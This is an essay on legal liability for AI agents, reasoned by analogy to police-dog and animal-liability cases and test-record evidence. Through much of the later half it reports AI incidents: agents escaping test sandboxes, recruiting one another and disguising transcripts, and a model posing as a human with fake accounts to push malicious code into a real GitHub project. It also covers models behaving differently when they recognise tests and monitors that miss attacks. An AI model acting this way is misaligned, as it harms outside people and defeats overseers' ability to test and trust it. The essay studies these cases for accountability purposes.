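Senior people's knowledge still matters for punitive damages and their personal liability. In California, a company generally owes punitive damages for an employee's misconduct only if an officer, director or managing agent approved it, took part in it, or knew the employee was unfit and consciously disregarded the danger. Executives are usually personally liable only for wrongs they directed or took part in, which is close to the test the court applied to Kruithoff.

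### Which warning signs carry over

A refused request for safety work is the most useful of Springboro's warning signs, because it shows what the supervisor had been told. The supervisor in Springboro allegedly refused because of overtime. Suppose engineers ask for two weeks to check whether their agents can get out of a test environment, and a manager refuses because of a launch date. If the agents then get out, the manager can hardly say that the risk never occurred to him. But safety staff will often want more time than they get, and a manager who seriously considers a request and refuses it for a good reason is not indifferent.

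Companies may respond by discouraging engineers from putting such requests in writing. *Kerr* offers some protection against this, because West Palm Beach lost even though it had thrown away its reports.

Incident counts are harder to interpret, because a company that runs ten times as many agents as last year will probably have more incidents even if each agent has become safer. California alleges 80 or more losses of control at OpenAI, but nobody can say whether that is a high rate without knowing the number of tests. A court should look at both the rate, which shows how risky each run is, and the total, which shows how much harm the company is causing.

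Developers have less excuse than Springboro for relying on a small sample. Nobody could test Spike on a thousand suspects to measure how often he bit, but a developer can run an agent through a thousand simulated tasks, though those tests may not accurately predict what the agent will do for a customer.

It is also risky to let a safety team oversee itself, because it may go easy on its own work or lack the power to fix the problems it finds. Clark reported the problem but says his superiors refused to fix it. A safety team that can object to a launch but not delay it has the same difficulty. The company needs someone outside the team who reads its reports and has the power to act on them.

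Overdue evaluations are weaker evidence than they look. The Ohio Attorney General told police after *Campbell* that a lapsed certificate may count against a handler and others, but Spike had been recertified before both bites. The lapse mainly showed how badly the department ran its dog unit. Similarly, a company that launches an agent before finishing a safety evaluation its own policy requires has probably been careless, but McKeague's point about causation still applies, so the victim must show that the evaluation would have prevented the harm. Hugging Face might be able to show this, because if agents were already escaping in May and June, as California alleges, a proper check of the test environment would probably have found the way out.

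### Whether an updated model is still certified

Spike's certificates lasted about two years. Regular retesting makes sense for dogs because they forget their training. An unchanged AI model does not forget, although the websites and security systems it encounters will change. The greater danger is that the developer replaces the model overnight but keeps the product's name, as if Springboro had bought a new dog, called it Spike and kept using the old certificate.

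The operator can also make an evaluation out of date by giving the agent new tools or a different kind of task, or by removing a safeguard. Clark testified that Spike had learned to bark and hold in exercises unlike anything he did on duty. OpenAI ran its July test without the filters that its products use, so any evaluation of the models with those filters would have been a poor guide to what they would do without them.

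An AI evaluation should therefore expire when something relevant changes, not on a fixed date. Developers who update their models often shouldn't have to repeat every test after every small fix. As with monitoring, the amount of retesting should grow with the harm the change could cause. A purely cosmetic change, such as a new font, needs no retesting.

The developer should usually be responsible for this retesting, because the florist can't do it and may not know about the update. If the new version cancels the fishmonger's reservation when the old one would have asked first, the fault is mostly the developer's. But if the developer warned the florist that the agent could now change other people's bookings and she ignored the warning, she made much the same mistake as Kruithoff allegedly did.

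## Florida v. Harris and what test records prove

Kruithoff's department kept records but never added them up. A supervisor who does read a dog's records still has to decide how far to trust them. The US Supreme Court's main statement on that question is *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a case about drug detection rather than biting. The Court trusted a dog's results in controlled tests more than its results in the field. A developer whose AI agent has done harm will likewise want a court to trust its safety tests more than the agent's record in use.

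### Aldo and the truck

On 24 June 2006 Officer William Wheetley stopped Clayton Harris's truck in Liberty County, Florida, because its number plate had expired. Harris was shaking, had an open can of beer in the cup holder and refused to let Wheetley search. Wheetley walked his German shepherd, Aldo, around the truck. Aldo alerted at the driver's door handle, which was his trained response to smelling any of five drugs. Wheetley found none of the five, but he found 200 loose pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. Harris admitted that he regularly cooked it at home. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo alerted at the same handle, and this time Wheetley found nothing of interest.

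Police may search a vehicle without a warrant if they have probable cause, which means roughly a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. Harris argued that Aldo's alert did not give police probable cause. The opinion on FindLaw describes the state's evidence about Aldo's training. Aldo had completed a 120-hour course with another handler in 2004 and earned a one-year certificate from a private company. The certificate had lapsed, like Spike's in Springboro, although Florida did not require one. Aldo and Wheetley took a 40-hour refresher course together in 2005 and trained for four hours a week, with drugs hidden in some vehicles and buildings and none in others. According to the monthly logs, Aldo always found the drugs and earned the higher of two possible grades every day.

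Wheetley's field records were much less complete. He kept them only for alerts that led to an arrest, so they left out false alerts.

The Florida Supreme Court ruled for Harris. It required the state to produce a set of documents in every case, including field records that showed how often the dog had alerted when no drugs were found. An officer who had not kept such records could never have probable cause. The judges worried that handlers might cue their dogs, knowingly or not, and that a dog might react to a lingering smell after the drugs were gone.

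### Why the Supreme Court preferred tests

Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, reversed that decision. She rejected any fixed checklist because probable cause depends on all the circumstances, and she wondered how a rookie dog could ever satisfy this one. Her other reason matters more for AI. On the road, nobody knows whether the dog is right. If a dog walks past a car full of cocaine, the officer lets the car go and never learns that the dog missed it. If the dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the drugs may be too well hidden, or they may be gone but have left a smell. Harris used methamphetamine every few days and had probably left its smell on the door handle. But in a test, the people who hid the drugs know when the dog should alert.

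A court may presume that an alert justifies a search if a genuine organisation has certified the dog in a controlled setting, or if the dog has recently passed a training program that tested it. According to *Supreme Court*, a commentary the UNC School of Government published the day after the ruling, the presumption normally holds even if no records show that the dog has done well in the field.

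The defendant can challenge the presumption by arguing that the test was too easy, that the dog did badly in it, or that the handler cued the dog on the day of the search. He can also bring up the field record, though it may not prove much. Harris's lawyer did not question Aldo's training in the trial court. Harris first asked in the Supreme Court whether Aldo had faced enough blind tests, in which the handler doesn't know where the drugs are. That was too late, so the Court never decided whether Aldo's tests were good.

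Kagan added that police have a strong incentive to train accurate dogs, because an inaccurate one wastes their time. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, because an officer who wants to search a truck is better off with a dog that alerts easily. AI developers have similarly mixed incentives, because customers want a safe agent but the company wants to launch before its competitors.

### What a certificate leaves out

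Kagan was right that a test measures a dog's errors better than a traffic stop does. But the officer at the roadside needs to know how likely the car is to contain drugs. That depends partly on how common drugs are among the cars the dog sniffs, a figure called the base rate, which no certificate includes.

Suppose a dog alerts to 95% of cars with drugs and 5% of cars without. If 1 car in 10 has drugs, then among 1,000 cars the dog alerts to 95 of the 100 that have them and 45 of the 900 that don't, so 95 of its 140 alerts, or 68%, are correct. If only 1 car in 100 has drugs, the same dog with the same certificate gives 95 correct alerts and 495 false ones among 10,000 cars, so only 16% of its alerts are correct.

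Courts refuse to put a number on probable cause, so nobody can say for certain that 16% is too low. The law professor Richard Myers used this kind of arithmetic in 2006 to argue that an alert should not establish probable cause without some other ground for suspicion. His objection is strongest when police take a dog past every car in a queue, and weaker for a driver like Harris, whose behaviour had already made it more likely that he had drugs.

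Monitoring software for AI agents has the same problem. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad runs, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and watches agents that misbehave in 1 run out of 10,000. Only about 1 alert in 530 would be genuine, and the staff would soon stop reading them. The operator could truthfully say it had a monitor, but a careful operator would have made sure the alerts were accurate enough to be worth answering.

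### Handlers who influence the result

Harris raised his point about blind tests late, but it was a good one. In 2011 Lisa Lit and two colleagues at the University of California, Davis, had 18 handlers and their dogs search rooms that contained no drugs or explosives. They falsely told the handlers that pieces of paper in some rooms marked where the scent was. The handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them wrong, and in the rooms with paper the alerts clustered at the marks. The experiment cannot show whether the dogs were reacting to their handlers or the handlers were seeing alerts that never happened. An ordinary test would miss either problem, because a handler who knows where the drugs are will steer the dog towards them.

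The Supreme Court set no minimum standard for a test, so a "bona fide organization" could certify a dog after any number of trials, whatever its error rate. EPIC, a US privacy group, had filed a brief asking the Court to require background research and national standards for techniques like dog sniffs.

In *United States v. Thomas* (2013), decided after *Harris*, the government gave the defence a dog's records with parts blacked out. The Ninth Circuit held that the defendant was entitled to more and that the error was not harmless. A defendant can do little to challenge a test if the other side chooses which results to show.

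*United States v. Bentley* (2015) concerned Lex, a police dog in Illinois who alerted 93% of the time. Officers found drugs after 59.5% of his alerts, and his handler rewarded him every time he alerted. Judge Wood of the Seventh Circuit thought this hardly better than a coin flip, but upheld the search based on all the evidence. Lex's figures are worse than she suggested, because together they mean that officers found drugs in at least 55% of the cars he sniffed. They could have searched every car without a dog and done nearly as well. Lingering smells do not explain why Lex alerted to almost every car, though, as Kagan would have pointed out, some of the cars where officers found nothing may have smelled of drugs.

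### What a thousand clean runs prove

A record of 1,000 test runs without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that an AI agent's failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%, which would allow about 3,000 failures in a million runs. If the agent fails in a share *p* of runs, the chance of 1,000 clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is three divided by the number of clean runs, so showing that an agent fails less than once in a million runs would take about three million clean runs.

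A 0.3% failure rate may be good enough for the florist, who sends her agent on a few errands a week. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July test, and at 0.3%, 20,000 agents would produce about 60 failures. At 0.1%, they would still produce about 20, and an agent with that failure rate has a better than one in three chance of completing 1,000 test runs without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that runs are independent and that the test resembles real use. The first assumption failed in July, when OpenAI's agents recruited one another, and the second failed in a British test the same month.

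### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was measuring how well seven models could hack. Each agent had to break into a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had deliberately left the internet connection on and the developers' classifiers off. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the agents' misconduct had begun three days earlier.

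AISI counted 19 actions outside the agents' task, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the worst run, the testers' instructions mistakenly ruled out the route the model was supposed to take. After permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the model emailed them while posing as a human user and, after an outsider warned them about its code, created a second fake account to vouch for the change. When a reviewer objected,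 the model called the problem an "honest mistake" and pretended to fix it while trying to put the code back, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The faulty instructions are only part of the explanation, because the model also went out of bounds in some runs with correct ones.

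Little in Mythos 5's earlier test record suggested it would do this. Before its release, Anthropic had judged its behaviour in tests "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8, an older model. The company called the conduct in AISI's test "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen such manipulation of real people in an internal evaluation. Anthropic's tests may have been accurate about everything they covered, but that is not evidence about behaviour they didn't cover, just as a certificate for finding cocaine is no evidence that a dog is safe around children.

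Anthropic then did the reverse of what Kagan recommended and gave a handful of real events more weight than a large body of test results. Its *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Mythos 5.1, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. This was sensible, because Kagan distrusted field records on the grounds that an empty truck does not show whether the dog was wrong, whereas fake accounts and malicious code on GitHub leave little doubt about what the model did.

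### What the replays found

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI reran the attack without a connection to the real internet. An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In some runs they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while software simulated the internet's responses. In others they stopped the run and asked the model about the maintainer.

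After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but when left to continue, it attacked anyway. It still attacked in every run with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five other models also attacked in situations where they said that attacking would cause harm. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models. For a court, a model's answers about what it should do are therefore poor evidence of what it will do, and a developer that tests an agent mainly by asking it questions has not adequately tested its behavior.

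Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was fake. In 90% of the answers the researchers checked, it cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep one. The clearly invalid reasons always favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training methods needed to find its cause.

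Bot Mutiny reports that in Anthropic's own replays from an early point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time after the company edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might suffer. The same kind of edit made little difference once the attack was under way. The model stopped by itself in 2% of those replays, and in 5% when the edited record showed that its targets were real.

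AISI's 16 additions, by contrast, had no effect, but AISI started its replays when the malicious code was ready to send, so both studies suggest that the model is much easier to stop early. They also changed different things, since Anthropic rewrote the model's own reasoning while AISI added facts to a summary. In both studies an AI model simulated the outside world and other models classified the results, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

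### When a model recognises the test

AISI also wanted to know whether the incident was a fluke. It wrote 100 simulated hacking tasks in which a model could go after an outsider, and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to one:

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
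| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Both models scored zero, but for different reasons. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack an easier target. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, which is more reassuring. Even so, 300 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. AISI ran each of its 100 tasks three times, so the runs were not fully independent and the upper limit could be closer to 3%.

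A bigger problem is that the newer Anthropic models more often suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may explain part of the newer models' improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that they behaved better because they had recognised the test. Both explanations may be right, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

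The effect could be large. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 3% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see a failure rate of 0.3%, a tenth of the real rate. Running more tests would make their estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Anthropic has tried to measure this awareness inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's tools linked awareness of a test to something the model did in 43% of the audit transcripts for a later model, Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

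A model that recognises a test may also behave worse. OpenAI's agents knew in July that they were in a hacking test, and they attacked Hugging Face partly to do well in it. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated. Its developer could reasonably argue that an attack on a target the model considers imaginary proves little. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that Mythos 5 wrongly described a real person as simulated, so a model's belief that nothing is real gives outsiders no protection. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also shows why testers accept the uncertainty, since AISI could look for this behaviour before the model's public release without endangering anyone.

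### Where the comparison with Aldo breaks down

Kagan trusted controlled tests because the examiner knows the right answer. Her argument also depends on the dog behaving in the test roughly as it does on the road, which she had little reason to doubt. A dog may well perform better in a familiar training yard, but it doesn't know it is being certified, and it doesn't hold back a false alert because an examiner is watching. It also can't alter its own records. Wheetley wrote Aldo's logs, so a lawyer who distrusted them could cross-examine him.

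Neither assumption is safe for an AI agent. Some of the transcripts from OpenAI's test were partly false because the agents had disguised what they did, and Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts on GitHub when people challenged those posts. A lawyer could question the engineers about this, but the engineers may know less about it than the logs record.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer precedent than police dogs for AI models that behave differently when tested. In 2015 US regulators revealed that the company had programmed the cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had uncovered the difference by measuring exhaust in ordinary traffic. Volkswagen's engineers cheated on purpose, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In either case,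 test results are weak evidence of behaviour in ordinary use, so someone has to check that behaviour directly.

The checklist that the Supreme Court rejected for dogs therefore suits AI agents fairly well. Florida's judges wanted field records that Wheetley had never kept and could not have reconstructed. A developer usually has logs of what its agents did and can search them years later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases of its models breaking into real systems during tests, and found three. The scan missed some transcripts, and a fourth case turned up in August, seven months after it happened. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. AISI has reviewed about 40,000 of its own, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's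 Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Such a search can still miss misconduct that looks innocent in writing. In one of Anthropic's other incidents, a monitoring program would probably not have flagged the attack, because the model's reasoning made it sound legitimate. A court should therefore give more weight to an agent's actions than to its explanation, especially if the victim's own logs confirm those actions.

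### Replays as evidence of causation

An AI agent can face the same situation hundreds of times with one thing changed. Dog law has no equivalent to these replays. In *Campbell*, Judge McKeague doubted that more training would have prevented the bites, but nobody could test that by repeating the encounter with a better-trained Spike.

AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary. If Mythos 5 had harmed the maintainer, a court might have asked whether a plain prohibition would have prevented it. AISI's replays come close to answering that question. The prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, or 88%. That would be ample for a negligence claimant, who has to show only that the precaution would more probably than not have prevented the harm. AISI's lawyers could fairly object that the prohibition came on top of 16 other additions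 and appeared in a summary, not in the original instructions, but the claimant could answer these objections with another set of replays.

She would need the model to run them, but the developer controls it and could retire it or refuse access to its full written reasoning. For the study of Mythos 5, Anthropic and AISI agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could see the unredacted transcripts, and AISI is also sharing them with METR for an independent review. The maintainer of a small software project could not negotiate that alone. Courts should apply the principle in *Thomas* and require a developer that relies on its test results to hand over the rest of the record and let the victim's expert rerun the model. A judge can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the material.

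Clean test results should still count in a developer's favour, particularly if outsiders designed the tests and the developer also checked what its agents did for customers. But a developer that knows its model often recognises tests cannot reasonably rely on tests alone. The florist can rely on them more safely, since she cannot tell whether her booking assistant behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. If the developer advertises a good test record without mentioning that possibility, the fishmonger's complaint is mainly against the developer.

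## Flanders v. Goodfellow and the owner's knowledge of danger

Under the common law's main rule on pets and farm animals, an owner who knows his animal is dangerous is liable for the resulting harm, however careful he is. An owner who doesn't know is liable only if he was careless, and for nineteen years New York didn't hold him liable even then. In April 2025, in *Flanders v. Goodfellow*, a case about a postal worker bitten by a dog, the state's highest court abandoned that position, partly because it gave owners little incentive to learn what their animals were like. Applying a knowledge rule to AI raises the same worry, since a developer that tests an agent may find out that it is dangerous and then be liable for the resulting harm, however careful the developer is.

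### Wild animals and domestic animals

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, has separate rules for wild and domestic animals. Under section 22, reproduced by Lewis & Clark Law School, the owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for physical harm it causes. A wild animal is one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. The owner need not have known that the animal was dangerous, so it is no defense that his tiger had always been gentle. Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003), a chapter of jury instructions, limits this liability to injuries that come from a dangerous tendency that is characteristic of such animals or that the keeper had reason to know about, so someone who tripped over a sleeping tiger would probably have to prove negligence.

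Under the scienter rule in Section 23, an owner is strictly liable if he knows or has reason to know that his animal has dangerous tendencies "abnormal for the animal's category", and the harm results from one of them. An owner who knows that his dog chases cyclists is strictly liable when it knocks one off a bicycle, but not when it trips a guest in the hallway.

A badly injured claimant can lose because of the word "abnormal", as happened in the Washington Court of Appeals' *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015). Rodney MacHugh bought a young ram in 2012, choosing the friendliest of three that the seller had bottle-raised, and kept it on his neighbour Jay Rhodes's land. Rhodes used to pet it. One day it butted him from behind and kept attacking him for up to half an hour, until another neighbour distracted it. Rhodes, who was 82, suffered concussion, five broken ribs and a broken sternum and shoulder.

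He refused to accuse his friend of negligence. Instead he argued that the owner of any ram should be strictly liable, because everybody knows that rams are dangerous. The judges replied that aggression is normal for rams, and that the temper which makes a ram dangerous also makes it useful for breeding. A ram's owner must take more care than a ewe's owner, but the victim has to prove that the owner failed to do so.

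### The myth of the free bite

The scienter rule is popularly called the one-bite rule, a name also used in Dog Bite Law's online guide, *Restatement of Torts*. Despite the name, an owner avoids liability for a dog's first bite only if the owner had no earlier sign of danger, was not careless, and lives in a state without a dog-bite statute. A previous bite is the most obvious sign, but a growl or a snap can be enough.

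Under the Restatement, a person has "reason to know" something if he already has information from which a reasonable person would infer it. He does not have to look for more. "Should know" also covers facts that a careful person would have found out. The difference matters a good deal for a company with millions of transcripts that nobody has read, though it seldom matters for an owner who lives with his dog.

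### The dog at the window

*Flanders v Goodfellow*, which the New York Court of Appeals decided in 2025, arose from a dog bite on 8 December 2018. Stephen and Michelle Goodfellow's mailbox was missing, so Rebecca Flanders drove up to their house to leave a package on the porch. She heard barking and waited in her vehicle until she was sure the dog was indoors. When Stephen opened the door to meet her, the dog, which weighed about 70 pounds, slipped past him. It lunged at her neck and bit her shoulder as she raised her hand. She needed several operations on a torn muscle.

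The Goodfellows said they had no idea the dog was dangerous. Stephen testified that he had never seen it growl or bare its teeth, and that nobody had ever complained. But two other postal workers swore that it had behaved viciously over several years of deliveries, barking, snarling and slamming its head into the glass beside the front door. One said it tried to bite him through the window and left saliva on the pane. The other had not reported the dog's behavior because the horseshoe driveway would let him get away quickly.

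The lower courts dismissed Flanders's claim because nothing showed that the Goodfellows were at home during these episodes. Judge Halligan, writing for a unanimous Court of Appeals, sent the claim back for trial. Both postal workers had said that anyone in the house would have noticed the dog's behaviour, and a jury could believe them. She also mentioned the dog's fight with another dog at the trainer's, and Michelle's evidence that strangers never came into the house, though Michelle had not explained whether the dog was the reason.

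Flanders could therefore try to prove knowledge without evidence of an earlier bite, a complaint or an admission. New York also defines the vicious propensity she had to show broadly, to include any tendency to behave in ways that endanger other people.

### The bull in the barn

The lower courts had dismissed Flanders's second claim, for negligence, because of *Bard v. Jahnke* (2006). Bard, a carpenter, was repairing cow mattresses in a dairy barn when a breeding bull repeatedly slammed him into the pipes of a stall. Nobody had warned him that the bull roamed loose there. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Bard v. Jahnke*, the trial judge ruled for the farm because its owner had not known that Bard was coming. The Court of Appeals went further and held that the owner of a domestic animal was liable only if he knew or should have known of its vicious propensities. None of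 the farm's bulls had attacked anyone before, so Bard lost, even if a careful farmer would have tied this one up.

This made New York an outlier. By 2015, 36 states expressly allowed negligence claims over animals, and none of the other 14 had expressly rejected them. New York's judges made some exceptions. In 2013 they allowed a claim by a driver who had hit a cow that wandered onto the road, but two years later they refused to extend that exception to dogs. In 2020 they decided that a veterinary clinic could be liable in negligence for an animal in its care. Meanwhile, a lower court felt bound to dismiss a claim by a man hit by a metal bicycle rack that a dog was dragging through a busy street, and called the result "most unsatisfactory".

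In *Flanders* the court overruled *Bard*. Halligan saw no good reason to exempt animal owners from the duty of care that the law imposes on cyclists, drivers and manufacturers. The *Bard* rule made victims bear the losses from other people's carelessness, and it gave owners "little reason to familiarize themselves" with their animals' habits or to guard against them. A victim can now claim strict liability if the owner knew or should have known of the danger, negligence if the owner was careless, or both. The court did not decide whether Stephen Goodfellow had been careless. Flanders has a reasonable case, because Goodfellow opened the door to a stranger while a large dog was loose behind him, in a house that strangers never entered.

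### Statutes that ignore what the owner knew

Flanders would not have needed either argument in California. California's *Civil Code section 3342* makes a dog's owner liable to anyone the dog bites while they are in a public place or lawfully in a private one, "regardless of the former viciousness of the dog". The section specifically protects people delivering the mail.

The section's exemption for police and military dogs protects only government agencies, and only from claims under the section, so a victim can still sue in negligence. It applies only if the dog was defending itself against provocation or helping an employee catch or hold a suspect, investigate a crime, execute a warrant, or defend someone. The agency loses the exemption if the victim had no part in whatever prompted the use of the dog and nobody suspected him of taking part. It also loses the exemption if it has not adopted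 a written policy on when to use dogs.

On this wording, Harrold would have had no claim under section 3342 if the police had a written policy, because he was the suspect, but the woman asleep in *Vathekan* would have had a claim. The rule on uninvolved victims avoids the argument in *Irish* over what a handler intended, because it depends on who the victim was. The policy condition is weaker, because an agency has to adopt a policy but the section doesn't require the policy to be good or officers to follow it. Springboro had a policy, but it was copied from a website and missing from its patrol officers' manuals.

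California's courts have also limited the main rule. In *Priebe v. Nelson* (2006), a dog seriously injured a worker at the kennel where its owner had left it. The California Supreme Court held that people who look after dogs for a living accept the risk of a bite, unless the owner hid what he knew about the dog. A security firm that agrees to test an AI agent is in a similar position to the kennel worker, but Hugging Face was not, because it had not agreed to anything.

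### Finch, Hyatt and the limits of an exemption

Washington has a similar dog-bite statute, but its exemption is only a few words long. Since 2012, strict liability has not applied to "the lawful application of a police dog". The Washington Supreme Court had to decide what that phrase means in *Finch v. Thurston County* (2016). In November 2010, Officer Bryent Finch was helping a sheriff's deputy and his dog, Rex, search a dark, disused brewery for a burglar. Rex found the suspect, and the deputy called the dog back. On the way back, Rex bit Finch in the groin, and the deputy had to pull the dog off.

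The majority found a lawful application even though nobody had ordered the bite, because Rex was on duty, trained for police work and doing the job the deputy had brought him to do. Some police dogs learn to bite without a command, for instance when someone attacks the handler, and the majority did not want every such bite to cost a city money. Chief Justice Madsen argued in dissent that the search had ended when the deputy called Rex back, and that a dog that ignores its recall and attacks a colleague is not under control. She wrote that the majority's reasoning would extend the exemption to a dog that mauled children in a park on its way to a fleeing felon. The court split 5–4, according to the Associated Press' *Officer's claim over K9 bite denied* (2016).

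Madsen has the better argument. The exemption's sponsor told legislators that she wanted to stop frivolous suits by people under arrest, and Finch was not under arrest. The majority pointed out that victims can still sue for negligence, but Finch had voluntarily dropped his negligence claim, which may have left him with only workers' compensation.

Minnesota's dog-bite statute has no police exemption. In *Hyatt v. Anoka Police Department* (2005), officers went to a barn to arrest Andrew Hyatt, who hit one of them and ran. A police dog seized his wife Lena by the leg and arm instead of him, and he escaped. The city argued that applying the statute to police dogs would be absurd. The Minnesota Supreme Court disagreed, because the statute covers "any person" who keeps a dog, and a city counts as a person.

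But another Minnesota statute allows officers to use reasonable force in an arrest, and the court held that this can protect them even when force directed at a suspect hurts a bystander. The city could therefore argue that the force was reasonable, even though the dog-bite statute made the owner's carefulness irrelevant. That argument would help the State Patrol much less in the case of Cristina Berrier, the car dealership employee whom a trooper's dog attacked while the trooper was having his vehicle serviced. In *Berrier v. Minnesota State Patrol* (2024), the same court held that the dog-bite statute binds the state as well as its cities, and noted that legislators had not changed the statute in the 19 years since *Hyatt*.

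### Horses on the road at night

English law divides animals by species. Under the UK Parliament's *Animals Act 1971*, anyone who keeps an animal of a dangerous species is liable for the damage it does, whatever the keeper knew. *Claims under the Animals Act 1971 and how to defeat them*, a guide by barristers at Exchange Chambers, quotes the Act's definition of a dangerous species. People do not commonly domesticate the species in the British Isles, and its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. The individual animal's good character makes no difference. In a 1957 English case that shaped the Act, a small dog barked at a tame, trained circus elephant, which chased the dog and knocked over a booth with people inside. The circus was held liable.

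For all other animals, section 2(2) sets three conditions. The damage must be of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if it happened. That likelihood must come from a characteristic that is not normal for the species, or is normal only "at particular times or in particular circumstances". The keeper must also have known of the characteristic. Judges have complained about this wording for decades. Deka Chambers (2021) quotes one who called it "oracular and opaque" and another who called it "grotesque".

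The House of Lords, then the highest court, interpreted it in *Mirvahedy v. Henley* (2003). Something unknown frightened three horses in a field in Devon one night. They broke through an electric fence and a wooden one and ran onto a main road, where one of them hit Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. The owners had fenced the field adequately, but the Lords held them strictly liable by three votes to two. Horses do not normally bolt through fences, but they do when they panic. The owners knew this about horses in general, which was enough even though these horses had never done it before.

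The dissenting judges thought this made the exception too wide, because almost any harmful behaviour is normal for an animal in some circumstances. Their objection is serious, because after *Mirvahedy* a careful owner can be strictly liable for an ordinary animal that behaved normally for its kind. In Washington, by contrast, Rhodes lost because his friend's ram had behaved as rams normally do.

The English approach would make owners liable for their AI agents in far more cases than the American one. Some of the tasks in OpenAI's test were impossible. If OpenAI knew that agents given impossible tasks look for ways to cheat, *Mirvahedy* suggests that this general knowledge might be enough, even if its agents had never broken into an outside company before July. The florist might also be liable if it became common knowledge that a normally well-behaved booking agent might take somebody else's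 slot when a warehouse has none free. She could no longer defend herself by saying that her agent had always behaved well.

### Species, breed or one dog

Dog law relies on categories, and it isn't obvious which one fits an AI model. A court could treat all AI agents as one species, each developer's models as a breed, or each model as a single dog.

The species view is too broad. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking tasks, some models often attacked outsiders and others never did. Classing every AI agent as a wild animal would put the florist's booking assistant in the same legal category as a tiger. A narrower category, such as agents able to break into computers, fits section 22 better, because people have had little time to domesticate these agents and they can do great damage unless restrained.

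The choice of category also determines what is abnormal. OpenAI's spokesman said that every major lab had identified the problem behind the July attack. Under section 23 that could be a defence, because a tendency that all advanced agents share is normal for them, as butting is for rams. But if all of them tend to escape and attack outsiders, the category starts to resemble wild animals, and OpenAI would be strictly liable under section 22 whatever it knew.

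Treating a developer's models as a breed has some support. A comment to section 23 suggests that courts might one day impose strict liability for especially dangerous breeds or sexes, though the judges in *Rhodes* declined to do so for rams. OpenAI could use the judges' argument about usefulness, because the skill that lets an agent break into a server also lets it find weaknesses for the owner to fix. The judges' other reasons do not help OpenAI. People have kept rams for thousands of years, and those most exposed to them usually know what they are like, whereas Hugging Face had no such familiarity with OpenAI's agents.

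Models from the same developer also resemble one another less than dogs of the same breed do. In the Institute's tasks, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked far more often than its successor, Mythos 5.1, while OpenAI's newer models attacked more often than its older ones.

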